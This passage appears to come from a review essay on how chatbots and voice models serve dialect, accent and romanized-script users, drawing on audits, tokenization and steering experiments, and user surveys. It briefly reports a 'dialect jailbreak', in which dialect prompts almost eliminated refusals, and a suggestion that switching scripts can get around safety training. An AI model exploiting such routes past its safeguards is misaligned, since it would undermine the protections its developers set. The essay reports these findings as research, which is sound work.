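In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) compared how chatbots respond to users who write in dialect with how they respond to users who state their identity. They asked two open models, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-3-VL-8B, to respond in one sentence to each of 2,219 sentence openings from Wikipedia on gender, race, religion and politics.

In three of the six conditions, the request began with a statement identifying the user as Black, Singaporean or White, such as "I'm Black Male and a Sales Executive". The other three had no such statement, and the request itself was in African American English, Singlish (colloquial Singaporean English) or Standard American English. The Singlish version included "Eh, I need help with this leh." In total, there were 2,219 × 6 × 2 = 26,628 responses.

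Stating a Black identity raised the rate of refusals and produced answers less similar to the original Wikipedia text. Writing in dialect cut refusals almost to zero and produced answers slightly closer to Wikipedia than those to standard English, but these answers were also more negative, particularly on politics and religion. Haq and Saldías call this a "dialect jailbreak" and attribute it to safety training that has taught models to react to explicit words like "Black" but not to the ways people write.

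Hofmann and colleagues had similarly found that models described African Americans fairly positively when the prompt named their race but negatively when only the dialect hinted at it. Both results suggest that a company can't test for dialect bias by adding "I am Black" to standard English prompts.

The evidence for the jailbreak is weaker than the number of responses suggests, because only one instruction represents each dialect and the sentence opening that follows it is always in standard English. The African American English instruction starts with "Yo" and asks for a "quick lil'" response, so its casual tone could have reduced refusals. The stated identities also include a gender and a job, which the dialect prompts leave out. The Black and White profiles give the cleanest comparison, since their wording is otherwise the same.

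Fewer refusals are compatible with the poor service from Rufus, because a model can be more willing to answer a dialect speaker and still misunderstand the question. Haq and Saldías also tested hardly any dialect that a model would need to understand.

### Auditing the whole conversation

Matched guise probing tests how a model describes a writer, while the Rufus audit measures how a chatbot treats the person writing to it. *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (Abeliuk, Alarcón and colleagues, 2026) argues that audits of how chatbots treat their users have been neglected. A model could pass every test of how it describes social groups and still give vaguer career advice to people whose messages suggest low status.

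They distinguish three kinds of signal about a user: names and similar markers, writing style and dialect, and stated identity. They recommend varying these separately and together, over several turns, and measuring more than one aspect of the reply. Dialect is harder to test this way because an auditor can put different names on identical requests, but putting a request in dialect changes its wording. The versions can match only in meaning, as in the dispute over the paired tweets.

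The case for testing longer conversations applies to Amazon's assistant, which now remembers details about each customer. Harvey and colleagues cleared the history after every question, which kept earlier questions from affecting later answers but meant they tested only first encounters. A test of single messages can't show whether a customer who gets links to the wrong jackets could rephrase the question and get a good answer, or whether the assistant learns over months to treat that customer differently.

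Abeliuk and colleagues tested social status rather than dialect. They put Chilean names associated with high or low social status in front of Spanish requests for advice and compared the replies of three models. Most effects were small and not significant. The clearest were in job advice, where GPT-4o mini wrote more positively to people with high-status names and Qwen-2.5 wrote more positively to people with low-status names. An audit of one chatbot is therefore weak evidence about another, even for the same group of users.

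### Voices and accents

Auditors can test voice assistants in the same way, by asking the same questions in different voices. *When Entanglement Lower-Bounds Disparity* (Shamsaie and Modarressi, 2026) reports such an audit of two live voice models, OpenAI's gpt-realtime-2 and Google's gemini-3.1-flash-live. A speech program read each of 120 short English texts in four speaking styles and 24 voices, which combined two genders, three age groups and four accents. Each model answered a comprehension question about each of the 11,520 recordings. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

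| Accent | gpt-realtime-2 | gemini-3.1-flash-live |
|---|---|---|
| General American | 93.8 | 94.6 |
| Indian | 91.2 | 92.5 |
| Spanish | 89.6 | 91.2 |
| Mandarin | 88.1 | 89.8 |

The two models had gaps of 5.7 and 4.8 points between the accents they handled best and worst. Both got nearly twice as many answers wrong for Mandarin-accented voices as for General American ones. The gaps between age groups were smaller, at 3.2 and 2.5 points.

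All the voices spoke the same sentences, with the same grammar and vocabulary, so the test measures only the effect of accent. It doesn't measure how these models would handle spoken dialect, such as a question without "is" or one in Bavarian.

The voices were also artificial, all generated by a Google speech program. OpenAI's model had the larger gap, so the result does not only reflect Google's model doing well with Google's voices. But if the program makes a Mandarin accent less clear than a real speaker would, both models would do worse with that accent. Shamsaie and Modarressi addressed this with 60 hours of real conversations, in which the differences between groups largely matched those from the artificial voices (a correlation of 0.86). That check covered open models whose internals they could examine, not the two commercial ones.

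Other voice models are less consistent. Bokkahalli Satish, Teleki and colleagues (2026), in *From Seeing it to Experiencing it*, put 40 questions to three open models in six accents, each with one male and one female voice. They measured how closely each reply matched the topic of the question, and counted the bottom quarter of each model's replies as low quality. Depending on the accent and gender, 15 to 33% of replies counted as low quality, but with so few questions the differences could be due to chance. Because each combination had only one voice, a low score might also reflect the speaker and not the accent.

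The 43 human participants noticed that in some exchanges, a model responded to an English question by asking the speaker to repeat it in English. One participant called this "very rude", and another thought it could be dangerous for someone trying to report a problem. The similarity measure could not distinguish such a reply from any other irrelevant one. *Decolonizing Linguistic Policies in Automated Speech Recognition* (2026) proposes that every audit of a speech system include fluent evaluators from the community for each variety, along with a local expert where the stakes are high. Test sets would include code-switching and indirect requests as well as ordinary ones, and auditors would have to report how many speakers they recorded and on what devices.

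## Experiments on the causes of the gap and on remedies

The Rufus audit found that the assistant failed when a question lacked the word "is", but nobody outside Amazon could inspect it to find out why. With open models, researchers can test a supposed cause by applying a remedy that should work if the cause is real and measuring whether the gap narrows. These are laboratory experiments without real customers, so they are better evidence about causes than about how much a service would improve.

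### Unfamiliar spelling

A table in *Different Perturbations, Different Mechanisms* (August 2026) shows how Llama-2-7B, an open model from 2023, splits the German question "Regnet es heute" ("Is it raining today"), its South Tyrolean version and four artificial alterations into tokens.

| Version | Tokens |
|---|---|
| Standard German | Reg + net + es + heute |
| South Tyrolean | Reg + nt + S + he + inte |
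| One letter changed at random | Reg + net + es + hel + te |
| Letters changed by sound rules | Reg + net + ec + hö + uta |
| Same letters, split differently | Reg + net + es + he + ute |
| One token swapped at random | Reg + zu + es + heute |

In Standard German, *heute* ("today") is a single token that appears often in the model's training data. The dialect word *heinte* is not in the vocabulary, so the tokenizer splits it into *he* and *inte*. At the start of a word, *he* is also the token for the English pronoun. The model has to infer "today" from two pieces unrelated to that meaning.

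If such splits cause the gap, a model trained on oddly spelled text should do better on dialect. Two researchers at Notre Dame tested this with continued pre-training, which means training an existing model further to predict the next token in new text. They used ordinary web pages in German, Italian and Arabic, not selected for dialect, and either left them all clean or applied one of the four alterations to half of the documents. They then froze the model, trained simple classifiers on its internal vectors using only standard-language examples, and tested them on dialect. The table shows the accuracy, in percent, of classifying the intent of German requests.

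| Further training | Standard German | Bavarian | South Tyrolean | Swiss German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.2 | 62.8 | 67.6 | 53.0 |
| Clean text | 95.5 | 71.7 | 72.5 | 51.9 |
| Random letter changes | 95.5 | 77.8 | 75.8 | 60.0 |
| Sound rules | 95.5 | 72.3 | 74.4 | 55.5 |
| Different splits | 95.2 | 67.2 | 71.5 | 51.3 |
| Random token swaps | 94.5 | 69.9 | 71.1 | 51.2 |

Training on text with random letter changes worked best, although the changes imitate no dialect. After that training, the model correctly recognized a South Tyrolean request for an alarm ("stell an Wecker af 10 in der friah"), which the original model had taken for a restaurant booking. The average gap between Standard German and the three dialects shrank from 33 to 24 points. The dialect average rose by 10 points, but training on clean text alone raised it by 4, probably because Llama-2 had learned mostly from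 English and needed more German of any kind. Only the other 6 points are therefore evidence that spelling matters.

In Arabic, by contrast, Llama-2 already cuts the standard language into pieces of about one letter each, so the dialects break up no further (5.46 tokens per word, against 5.43 for Standard Arabic). Practice on text with random letter changes did little or no better than practice on clean text. In sorting texts by topic, for example, the dialect average was 77.6% with letter changes and 76.8% with clean text. Spelling practice helps where dialect spelling causes extra splitting, so Arabic speakers' difficulties with this model must have other causes, such as different vocabulary.

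The alterations also seem to help in different ways. The researchers measured how well each model predicted text and how similar its vectors were for a standard sentence and its dialect counterpart. With clean text, different splits and token swaps, gains in accuracy correlated weakly with better prediction (about 0.4). With letter changes, they correlated with more similar vectors (0.81) but not with better prediction (0.01). For German, vector similarity rose from 0.78 to 0.90. The 0.81 correlation appears to rest on only eleven dialects in three languages, and the German ones had the most room to improve, so it may partly reflect differences between the languages.

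This did little harm to speakers of the standard variety, whose scores rose by 0.8 points on average over all tasks, against 3.0 points for dialect speakers. The exception was slot filling in Standard German, where scores fell from 30.8 to between 28.2 and 28.7, depending on the text the researchers used. Slot-filling scores in dialect rose from an average of 14.7 to 18.7 with letter changes, but a system that finds so few of the details would be useless to either group.

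A smaller trial on Qwen2-7B gave a similar result for recognizing intents in German, where training with letter changes raised the dialect average from 61.9% to 70.3%. Further training on clean Arabic text cut the model's score for recognizing names from 81.5 to 74.1 in Standard Arabic and from 66.4 to 53.6 in Egyptian, while training with letter changes left both scores almost unchanged. Each figure comes from a single run.

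The method takes only about 30 hours on one graphics card per run and needs no dialect data, so it suits the many dialects that have hardly any. The researchers tested only classifiers built on the frozen models, so it is not yet known whether the method improves a chatbot's replies.

### Do models process each script separately?

A model that treated romanized Hindi as a separate language might fail to use what it had learned from Hindi in Devanagari. In *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this by searching four Llama and Gemma models, with 1 to 9 billion parameters, for units that respond mainly to one language. Each unit was either a neuron, which is a single number inside a layer, or a feature, which is a recurring pattern that a separate program called a sparse autoencoder picks out of the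 model's vectors.

They converted sentences into Latin letters with a standard program, found the language-linked units again, and measured the overlap:

overlap = units found in both versions ÷ units found in either version.

Overlap is the number of units two versions share divided by the number of distinct units across both, so two versions with 100 units each that share 30 have an overlap of 30 ÷ 170 = 0.18. Between native-script and romanized versions of the same language, the overlap was mostly below 0.3. Between romanized text and English it was close to zero, so the models did not treat romanized Hindi as a kind of English. Even removing the accents from romanized text changed the set of units. Shuffling the words in a sentence, which destroys its grammar, changed the set much less, and the overlap for languages such as Chinese and Thai often exceeded 0.7. These units evidently respond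 far more to a language's written form than to its grammar.

Other studies seem to point the opposite way. In *RomanLens*, Saji, Husain and colleagues (2025) used the logit lens, a method that decodes a model's middle layers as if they were its last. When Llama-2 7B translated the French word for "door" into Hindi, pieces of the Latin spelling *darwaza* appeared in layers 20 to 29, before the Devanagari letters did. They call this latent romanization. They also inserted a word's vector from one prompt into another, and concluded that models encode the word's meaning similarly whether the first prompt used native or Latin script.

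In *The Latin Substrate*, Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues (2026) again found latent romanization when models converted Malayalam words into scripts such as Devanagari, Greek and Cyrillic. In Llama-3.1-8B, the vectors for each language's two scripts, tested in Hindi and Arabic, became easy to tell apart only in the later layers. A few of the model's attention heads, which pass information between tokens, largely controlled the output script. Copying the activity of five heads from a Devanagari prompt into a Latin-script one at every step made the model answer all 70 test prompts in Devanagari.

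Serbian allows the cleanest comparison, because people write it in both Latin and Cyrillic letters and can convert one into the other without loss. In *One Language, Two Scripts*, Karne (2026) compared the features that 30 sentences activated in five Gemma models. The features for the same sentence in the two scripts had an average overlap of 0.58, against 0.28 for unrelated sentences. The same-sentence overlap rose from 0.50 in the smallest model to 0.65 in the largest. Switching scripts changed the features slightly less than rephrasing the sentence in the same script did.

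Both sets of findings can be true because they describe different parts of the models. Verma and colleagues counted only units tied to particular languages, so they excluded any unit that responds to, say, the idea of a door in every language. Karne counted every active feature, including those shared across languages. A model could therefore share most of its handling of meaning across scripts while keeping separate units for reading and writing each script. Verma and colleagues also describe language-neutral and script-specific parts as existing side by side.

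The results still conflict in part, since Gurgurov and colleagues saw the scripts separate mainly in late layers, while the other study found separation at every depth. The two studies also used different texts. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) argues that models rarely encounter machine-romanized text, so using it changes both the script and the naturalness of the text. Serbian avoids that problem but is close to a best case, since its spelling is regular and training data contains plenty of it in both scripts. Neither design covers messages with missing vowels, such as "kya krna chaiye".

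The larger models in the study by Verma and colleagues translated romanized text fairly well even though their language-linked units hardly overlapped between scripts. This is evidence against separate processing as the main cause of wrong answers. Verma and colleagues suggest that separate processing might instead explain why changing a prompt's script sometimes gets around a model's safety training, but they did not test this.

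The findings suggest a remedy for one fault, replies in the wrong script. Gurgurov and colleagues averaged the difference between a model's vectors for Latin and native-script sentences, then added that difference to the model's vectors as it wrote. In one example, the model answered in romanized Hindi when given a Devanagari question about managing time, and the meaning stayed largely intact. However, pushing Llama toward non-Latin scripts occasionally switched Polish into Cyrillic and French into Arabic letters, so a service would need to turn the adjustment on only for people who want it. The researchers tested the method on open models, not in a product.

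### A separate expert for each script

If separation does no harm, developers might make use of it. In *Nile-Chat*, Shang, Abdine and colleagues (2025) built models for Egyptian Arabic, which people write in both Arabic letters and Arabizi. They trained one copy of Google's Gemma 3 4B on Egyptian text in Arabic script and another on Arabizi. They then merged the copies into a mixture of experts, a model in which a small router sends each token to some of several parallel parts, called experts. One version has only the two script experts, while the main version adds the original Gemma as a third and uses two of the three for each token. For comparison, they trained ordinary models on both scripts together.

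Five of their tests, which cover common sense and reading comprehension, exist in both scripts. The table gives each model's average accuracy. Guessing would score 35% on average.

| Model | Arabic script | Latin script | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, unchanged | 46.6 | 36.9 | 9.7 |
| Nile-Chat 4B, scripts together | 54.6 | 51.4 | 3.3 |
| Nile-Chat, two script experts | 57.2 | 54.1 | 3.0 |
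| Nile-Chat, script experts plus Gemma | 55.9 | 52.3 | 3.6 |
| Nile-Chat 12B, scripts together | 59.9 | 53.9 | 6.0 |

The original Gemma scored barely above chance in Latin script. Further training on Egyptian text closed about two-thirds of the gap, with or without separate experts for each script. The experts raised scores somewhat in both scripts, but the mixture also uses about 6 billion parameters per token instead of 4 billion, so its extra size may explain the gain. The lack of Arabizi in training looks like a more important cause of the gap than the lack of separate experts.

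These tests probably overstate the models' performance on Latin script. Claude produced the Arabizi for much of the training data and also prepared the benchmarks. The models may therefore have learned and been tested on one consistent spelling, while Egyptians spell less predictably.

The published tests do not measure whether this training made the models worse for people who write Standard Arabic or English, except on some translation tasks. Shang and colleagues added a small amount of English training data to the three-expert version to recover Gemma's original English performance, which suggests they expected some loss. They released the models publicly but tested them on benchmarks, not with users of a service.

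### Preference for the standard variety

A model can read a dialect well and still correct it. In one example from *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (July 2026), a text begins "But I ain't doing no dishes", and five of six models preferred the continuation "I'm going to stay in my room" to "Imma stay in my room".

The researchers started from tweets in African American English. Gemini 3 Flash translated each one into Standard American English and then back, which gave 17,479 matched triplets. Three native speakers checked 2,000 of them. The paper reports 91.3% agreement on meaning, which is how often all three gave the same judgment, not the share of translations they found accurate. The six open models have 14 to 70 billion parameters and came out in 2024 and 2025.

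In the first experiment, the models labelled the tweets as positive, negative or neutral. Depending on the model, 15% to 53% of tweets received a different label in the standard version. For comparison, the table also gives the share of tweets whose label changed between the original and its back-translation, both in African American English. That share is calculated from the paper's published consistency scores.

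| Model | Label changes in the standard version (%) | Label changes in the back-translation (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 15 | 5 |
| Phi-4 | 19 | 6 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 21 | 9 |
| Phi-3 Medium | 22 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 51 | 54 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 53 | 50 |

For the first four models, changing the dialect altered far more labels than rewording within the dialect, which is good evidence that dialect matters. DeepSeek and Llama changed their labels about as often after a rewording as after a change of dialect, so their figures of 51% and 53% mostly reflect erratic labelling of these tweets. The paper's conditional measure, cDGI, cannot remove this problem, because if a model labels at random, two matching labels make a third match no more likely.

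A changed label is not always wrong. As a check, the researchers ran a separate sentiment program, which gave both versions the same label for only 81% of the tweets. The program may share the models' bias, or translation may have changed the tone of some tweets.

The second experiment tested which dialect models are more likely to write. The researchers cut each tweet in two and compared two endings, one in each dialect, by perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a model. All six models assigned the standard ending a higher probability, even after an opening in African American English. This is partly expected, since a word like *hadda* is rarer than *had to* in any large collection of text.

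When the models had to choose an ending, the results were more mixed. After a dialect opening, four of the six chose the standard ending 55% to 70% of the time, while Gemma chose the dialect ending 63% of the time and DeepSeek split evenly. The choice also depended on where the researchers cut the tweet. Cutting at the midpoint raised Phi-4's share of dialect endings from 40% to 60%. The researchers attribute this to missing or repeated words where the halves of different versions met, and rely mainly on a comparison of probabilities, which barely changed with the cut.

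They also used that comparison to ask which features of the dialect matter most. They grouped sentences by whether they contained auxiliary forms such as *finna* ("about to"), markers such as the habitual *be* in "he be working", words before the verb as in "she done finished", or features of the whole clause. The last group, which includes negative concord (the use of two or more negative words for a single negation, as in "ain't nobody"), drew the strongest preference for standard English in every model. The score is summed over the whole ending, so longer or more heavily altered endings can also raise it. The ranking therefore suggests which features to examine further but doesn't precisely measure each one's effect.

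### Steering a model away from the standard

To reduce the preference without retraining, the researchers used activation steering, which adjusts a model's internal vectors while it runs. They took 7,000 pairs of openings, subtracted the vector for the standard version from the vector for the dialect version in each layer, and averaged the results. This gave a direction pointing from standard toward dialect. To find where the preference arises, they scrambled the dialect words in a sentence, restored one layer at a time, and kept the four layers whose restoration moved the model most toward dialect endings. In those layers, they changed the vector of every token:

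new vector = old vector + *β* × *w* × direction.

Here *w* is the layer's share of the adjustment, and the four shares add up to one. The strength *β* ranged from 0.1 to 1. The researchers chose it separately for each model by balancing the effect on dialect against damage to standard English.

On 2,000 new pairs, the models chose the dialect ending after a dialect opening 18 to 24 percentage points more often with steering. Phi-4's share rose from 39% to 58%. Extra training with LoRA, which adjusts a small set of added weights, gained only 6 to 12 points. Steering also made sentiment labels more consistent across dialects, raising Phi-4's agreement from 74% to 86%. The three native speakers, who were on the research team but did not know which text was steered, compared steered and unsteered continuations of 200 openings. They judged the steered one a better match for the dialect in 73%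 of cases and the unsteered one in 10%. They also found the dialect exaggerated less often with steering (5%) than without it (35%).

Steering did little harm to most models' performance in standard English. The rate at which they chose the standard ending after a standard opening fell by at most 3 points, and their scores on general knowledge and mathematics changed by no more than 2.5 points. Phi-3 did worse, as its perplexity on standard English rose by 19%. Too much steering also did harm. At full strength, it reduced the rate at which Phi-4 chose standard endings after standard openings from 89% to 68%.

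The results apply most directly to tools that complete or edit people's writing, where a preference for the standard language can lead the tool to replace the writer's own words. They are much less relevant to a chatbot that answers questions. A person who asks in African American English whether a jacket is machine washable needs a correct answer, and none of these experiments measured whether answers were correct. Nobody tested the steering in a product. Like CANVAS, it works only on models whose internal vectors a company can change.

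### Converting the message first

Normalization uses a program to rewrite dialect in the standard variety, or romanized text in native script, before the unmodified main system reads it. GPT-4o's conversions closed the script gap on the maternal health messages. This also supports unfamiliar spelling as a cause of the gap, because conversion makes the form familiar without changing the content.

Whether it pays depends on how often the conversion goes wrong. Suppose a system handles 90% of standard messages and 80% of dialect ones correctly, and a converter preserves the meaning of 95% of dialect messages. If every bad conversion leads to a failure, the system succeeds on

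0.95 × 90% = 85.5%

of dialect messages, so conversion halves the gap, roughly. The converter has to preserve the meaning of at least 80 ÷ 90 = 89% of messages to be worth using at all. Fixed rules can fall well short of this, as the attempt to restore romanized Bangla showed.

Conversion can also give different words the same spelling, as Latin spelling does in Bangla. Jayakumar and colleagues note that this is a particular problem when a program writes Chinese in Latin letters, because the text loses the characters that distinguish words with the same sound.

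One safeguard is to give the system the original text along with the converted version. The survey reports that Sun and colleagues compared ways of doing this for machine translation in 2022. Joining the two versions into one long input helped only marginally. The best method ran the same model on each version separately and averaged the probabilities it gave to each next word. This requires no change to the model's design, but the model must run once for each version. The researchers compared spellings of Indian and Turkic languages, so the result may not apply to dialects.

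A converter can make service worse for people who write in the standard variety, because the program that selects messages for conversion will sometimes rewrite one that was already clear. In the health study, translating native-script messages into English lowered scores slightly. Passing a message through the converter also delays the reply. Khullar and colleagues' proposal to reprocess only uncertain messages would limit both problems, but they measured its gains on stored messages, not in a live service.

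*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* criticizes a 2025 system by Klisura and colleagues that translates dialect questions about privacy policies into standard English before answering them. The paper argues that this conversion erases the dialect instead of reducing the bias against it. Shang and colleagues take a similar position on Arabizi. Earlier researchers treated it as noise to clean up, but Shang and colleagues wanted a model that reads and writes both Arabizi and Arabic script directly.

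The strength of the objection depends on what the system does with the converted text. If a bank's classifier uses it only to recognize a request for a new card, the customer never sees it and gets the card. If a writing assistant returns the standard version as an improvement, it replaces the writer's words with standard ones, as the six models tended to do. A chatbot falls between these cases because it may reply in the standard variety instead of the one the person used. A developer can prevent that by also giving the model the original message and telling it to answer in the user's variety, but a model that writes the dialect badly may then give a worse reply.

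## What users report and what is unfair about the gap

Whether a chatbot should answer in a person's dialect or only understand it depends partly on what that person wants. Researchers have asked German dialect speakers, Black Americans and bilingual people in several countries what they prefer. Some researchers also watched what people did when a chatbot handled their language badly.

### Changing one's language for the machine

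In Curaçao and Aruba, many people use Dutch, English, Spanish and the local Creole, Papiamentu (spelled Papiamento in Aruba). Of the 42 students in *Beyond Bilingual*, 74% named the Creole as their main language with family and 83% with friends, while 60% named Dutch for university. For talking to AI systems, 67% named English, which was not the top choice in any other setting. Their test conversations were also mostly in English.

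The paper suggests that students expected a chatbot to work best in English. It did not test this, and the chatbot always opened in English, so some students may have written in English only because the chatbot did. The explanation fits earlier work by Choi and colleagues, which the paper summarizes. Multilingual people in that study avoided languages they did not expect a system to handle, and changed how they spoke after it failed to understand them.

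In rare cases, students switched to English after the chatbot's reply was garbled or in the wrong language. One student wrote in Papiamentu about liking hot dogs and cheese pastries, and the chatbot replied in Spanish, although it had been instructed to answer in the student's language. The student then wrote in English, "Speak Papiamentu!" Another student received a confusing mix of Dutch and Papiamentu and switched to English to say that the question made no sense. In 89 to 97% of all switches, the student had just received a new question, but the chatbot ended nearly every turn with one, so this does little to explain why students switched.

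*My LLM might Mimic AAE* (Sandoval, Acquaye and colleagues, 2025) summarizes two studies of the effort that speakers of African American English make to use language technology. Cunningham and colleagues (2024) found that these speakers often have to adapt their speech before the technology understands them, which leaves them frustrated and alienated. Harrington and colleagues (2022) studied Black older adults, who expected trouble with voice assistants and had it, which made them more reluctant to use the devices to look up health information. Both studies concern speech more than typing, but they suggest that a service gap can drive people away as well as give them worse answers.

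### What German dialect speakers want

The table gives the share of the 327 German dialect speakers in *What Do Dialect Speakers Want?* who said each tool would be useful for their own dialect.

| Tool | Useful (%) |
|---|---|
| Virtual assistant that understands dialect | 71 |
| Virtual assistant that answers in dialect | 48 |
| Chatbot that understands dialect | 52 |
| Chatbot that answers in dialect | 34 |
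| Transcription of spoken dialect into Standard German | 61 |
| Transcription of spoken dialect into written dialect | 58 |
| Search engine that accepts dialect | 43 |
| Spelling or grammar checker for dialect | 25 |

Understanding dialect was about 20 points more popular than answering in it, for both assistants and chatbots. In their comments, several people worried that a machine's dialect would not match their own. Some objected to spellcheckers because they want their spelling to reflect local pronunciation and expected a program to replace it with an arbitrary standard. Nearly two-thirds opposed any standard spelling for their dialect.

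Opinions varied by region. Among the 46 Swiss respondents, 87% wanted assistants that understand dialect. The 58 speakers of Low German, a regional language of northern Germany with several proposed spelling systems, were more interested in chatbots that answer in it than other Germans and Austrians were.

The researchers recruited people through social media, mailing lists and dialect societies, and 115 of the respondents were active in preserving their dialect. Leaving them out hardly changed the ranking of the tools. The timing of the survey matters more, because in autumn 2023 only 14% of respondents knew of any tool that handled their dialect, so most were rating something they had never tried. The researchers also asked whether a tool would be useful, not whether the respondent would use it, and some people may have been thinking of their community.

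### Chatbots that write African American English

In *Not Like Us, Hunty*, Basoah, Reinecke and colleagues (2025) recruited 498 speakers of African American English, who watched two short videos and answered questions about details that are easy to miss, such as the colour of a woman's watch. A chatbot offered a suggestion for each question, and participants could accept or ignore it. The suggestions were in standard English for one video and in African American English for the other.

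Participants accepted the standard-English chatbot's suggestions slightly more often. They also trusted that chatbot more, found it more satisfying and less frustrating, and preferred it overall. Most of these differences were small. Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the individual scores, was 0.12 for accepting suggestions, 0.19 for trust and 0.44 for preference. Researchers often call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium.

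Participants' comments explain some of the preference for standard English. One said the dialect chatbot "sounds like a joke and not natural", and another did not want AI to write this way, especially if its programmer was not Black. Others enjoyed it, and one wrote, "Her answers felt more like me talking." A few called the dialect improper English, so part of the preference may reflect the low status that schools and employers give the dialect.

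A parallel group of 487 people who use Queer slang had no overall preference. They felt more connected to a chatbot that used the slang but found the standard one less frustrating.

The simulated chatbots used dialect phrases that GPT-4 had written in advance. The researchers kept the phrases that at least four of five checkers recognized as African American English. The statistics cover only the 399 participants who noticed the dialect during the test. Participants had not asked the chatbots to use dialect, and they might have judged a better imitation, or one they had chosen, more favorably.

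Sandoval and colleagues asked 104 Black Americans which English they would prefer in seven settings, including an assistant at work, a customer-service bot and automatic completion of text messages. The options were always standard English, always African American English, automatic detection, a switch that the user controls, or no preference. Most answers favoured either standard English or the switch. Standard English was the favourite for email, while automatic detection was more acceptable for text messages.

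Sandoval and colleagues also had 228 Black Americans rate text that three language models from 2023 and 2024 had written in African American English, on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). When asked whether a text contained features of the dialect, raters gave GPT-4o mini an average of 1.18, compared with 0.18 for transcripts of real Black speakers. The researchers take the ratings as evidence that models write credible African American English, but they also raise the possibility that the model overdoes it. Raters leaned slightly toward agreeing that Llama 3's imitations of tweets mocked Black Americans (0.14), but clearly disagreed that the real tweets did (−0.79).

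### Chatbots that mix languages

Bilingual people seem to prefer a chatbot that mixes languages, provided it does so well. Bawa, Khadpe and colleagues (2020), in *Do Multilingual Users Prefer Chat-bots that Code-mix?*, let 91 people in India talk to three chatbots. One wrote only English, one always mixed Hindi and English, and one added small Hindi cues to its messages and mixed more only if the user did. Human operators ran the chatbots because software at the time could not mix languages reliably.

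Participants rated the mixing chatbots as more human-like and better at conversation than the English one. The best predictor of their ratings was how well they said they knew the two languages. The chatbot that mixed constantly pleased fluent people most but risked putting others off, while the more cautious one got slightly lower but more consistent ratings. Bawa and colleagues recommend the cautious version when a company knows nothing about its users. They did not test a Hindi-only chatbot, so the results show only that people preferred mixing to English alone.

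*Strategies of Code-switching in Human-Machine Dialogs* tested how people respond when a chatbot mixes languages badly. Spanish speakers living in the United States played a game in which they and a GPT-4 chatbot guided each other along a route on a map, with about 50 people in each condition. When the chatbot changed language at random between messages, average enjoyment fell from 84 to 70 out of 100.

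A second experiment changed only the articles in front of nouns. In Spanish, "fork" is masculine (*el tenedor*) and "spoon" is feminine (*la cuchara*). Bilingual speakers often use the masculine *el* before any English noun, so "el spoon" sounds normal and "la fork" does not. Enjoyment was 86 with a chatbot that wrote only Spanish, 84 with one that wrote phrases like "el spoon", and 75 with one that wrote phrases like "la fork". People who got the natural mix drew more accurate routes than those who got plain Spanish. Route accuracy does not depend on opinion, so it is stronger evidence than the ratings that natural mixing helps people understand.

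### What self-reports can show

Surveys can reveal burdens and wishes that accuracy tests don't measure, such as annoyance at having to rephrase or dislike of chatbots that imitate how the user writes. They are much weaker evidence about the quality of the answers. A Bavarian who asks a question in dialect and gets a vague reply may report being satisfied, because they don't see the better reply that Standard German might have brought. Someone who expects bad service may blame their dialect for a bad answer that the chatbot would have given in any language.

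Even simple questions can get unreliable answers. *Beyond Bilingual* asked students whether they felt more comfortable switching languages with a chatbot than with a person, and then asked the reverse. People who agree with one statement should disagree with the other, but the answers were almost unrelated (a correlation of −0.15). In a comparison group of 20 international students, people who agreed with one tended to agree with the other. The paper found no support for its prediction that people would feel more comfortable switching with a person, but answers this inconsistent are weak evidence either way.

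Most samples also consist of volunteers who already use the technology. People who gave up on chatbots are less likely to join a chatbot study, so losing access altogether, the harm most relevant to them, is the hardest to measure with these samples.

### Why the gap matters

A worse answer does little harm to someone asking about the weather, but it can delay care for a pregnant woman who depends on a free WhatsApp service and may have nobody else to ask. In the health study by Khullar and colleagues, models more often classified an emergency as too vague to judge when the message was romanized. The gap is more unfair to people with few alternatives, who are often those whose languages have little training data.

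The gap also moves work from the company to the user. Suppose a chatbot understands 90% of messages in the standard variety and 80% in dialect, and people rephrase until they succeed. If every attempt has the same chance of success, a request takes an average of 1/0.9 = 1.11 messages in the standard variety and 1/0.8 = 1.25 in dialect. Over 100 requests, standard writers send about 11 extra messages and dialect writers 25. In practice, a request that fails once in dialect will probably fail again in dialect, so dialect writers have to either make more attempts than this estimate suggests or switch to the standard variety.

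Some people also pay more money. Many companies charge developers by the token, and some subscriptions limit use in a similar way. By Arimbur and colleagues' counts, an allowance on GPT-4o that covers 100 English sentences covers about 64 Hindi ones in Devanagari. On Sarvam-30B, a limit that allowed 100 sentences in native script would allow only 73 to 92 romanized ones in most of the Indian languages tested. The extra cost matters less to people using a bank's or shop's own chatbot, because the company pays, and it has shrunk as newer vocabularies split Indian scripts into fewer tokens.

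Complaints about correction are different because they can arise even when the chatbot understands everything. A writing tool that turns a dialect message into the standard variety changes how its author sounds to other people. Sandoval and colleagues' participants often wanted standard English in email, so the same correction can help one person and insult another. It is objectionable mostly because the writer did not ask for it.

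The gap can also sustain itself. Abeliuk and colleagues describe a "spiral of exclusion", in which models leave out the language of underrepresented groups and so marginalize those groups further. The experience of the students in Curaçao and Aruba suggests one way this could happen. If people use English with chatbots because they expect Papiamentu to fail, a company that checks its logs will find few messages in Papiamentu and conclude that hardly anyone wants it. The company then has neither the data nor an obvious commercial reason to improve.

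*Decolonizing Linguistic Policies in Automated Speech Recognition* goes further and argues that such choices amount to language policy. A list of supported languages, a fallback reply that exists only in English or a rule that treats mixed speech as noise can determine whose language counts, much as a school's or a court's rules do. The paper's examples come from speech systems, but text chatbots also have such lists and fallback replies. By this argument, the owner is responsible for a result they could have foreseen and changed, even if they had no bad intent.

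### Three standards of fairness

People who agree that the gap is unfair can still disagree about what would fix it. One standard requires equal scores across groups, another requires at least a minimum quality of service for every group, and a third gives priority to whichever group the system serves worst.

In this invented example, 1,000 people each ask a health chatbot one question. Of these, 600 write in the standard variety, 300 in romanized text and 100 in a dialect. The chatbot's owner can make only one change. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for each group and the total number of correct answers.

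| Choice | Standard (600) | Romanized (300) | Dialect (100) | Total correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 90 | 78 | 50 | 824 |
| Convert romanized text to native script | 90 | 84 | 50 | 842 |
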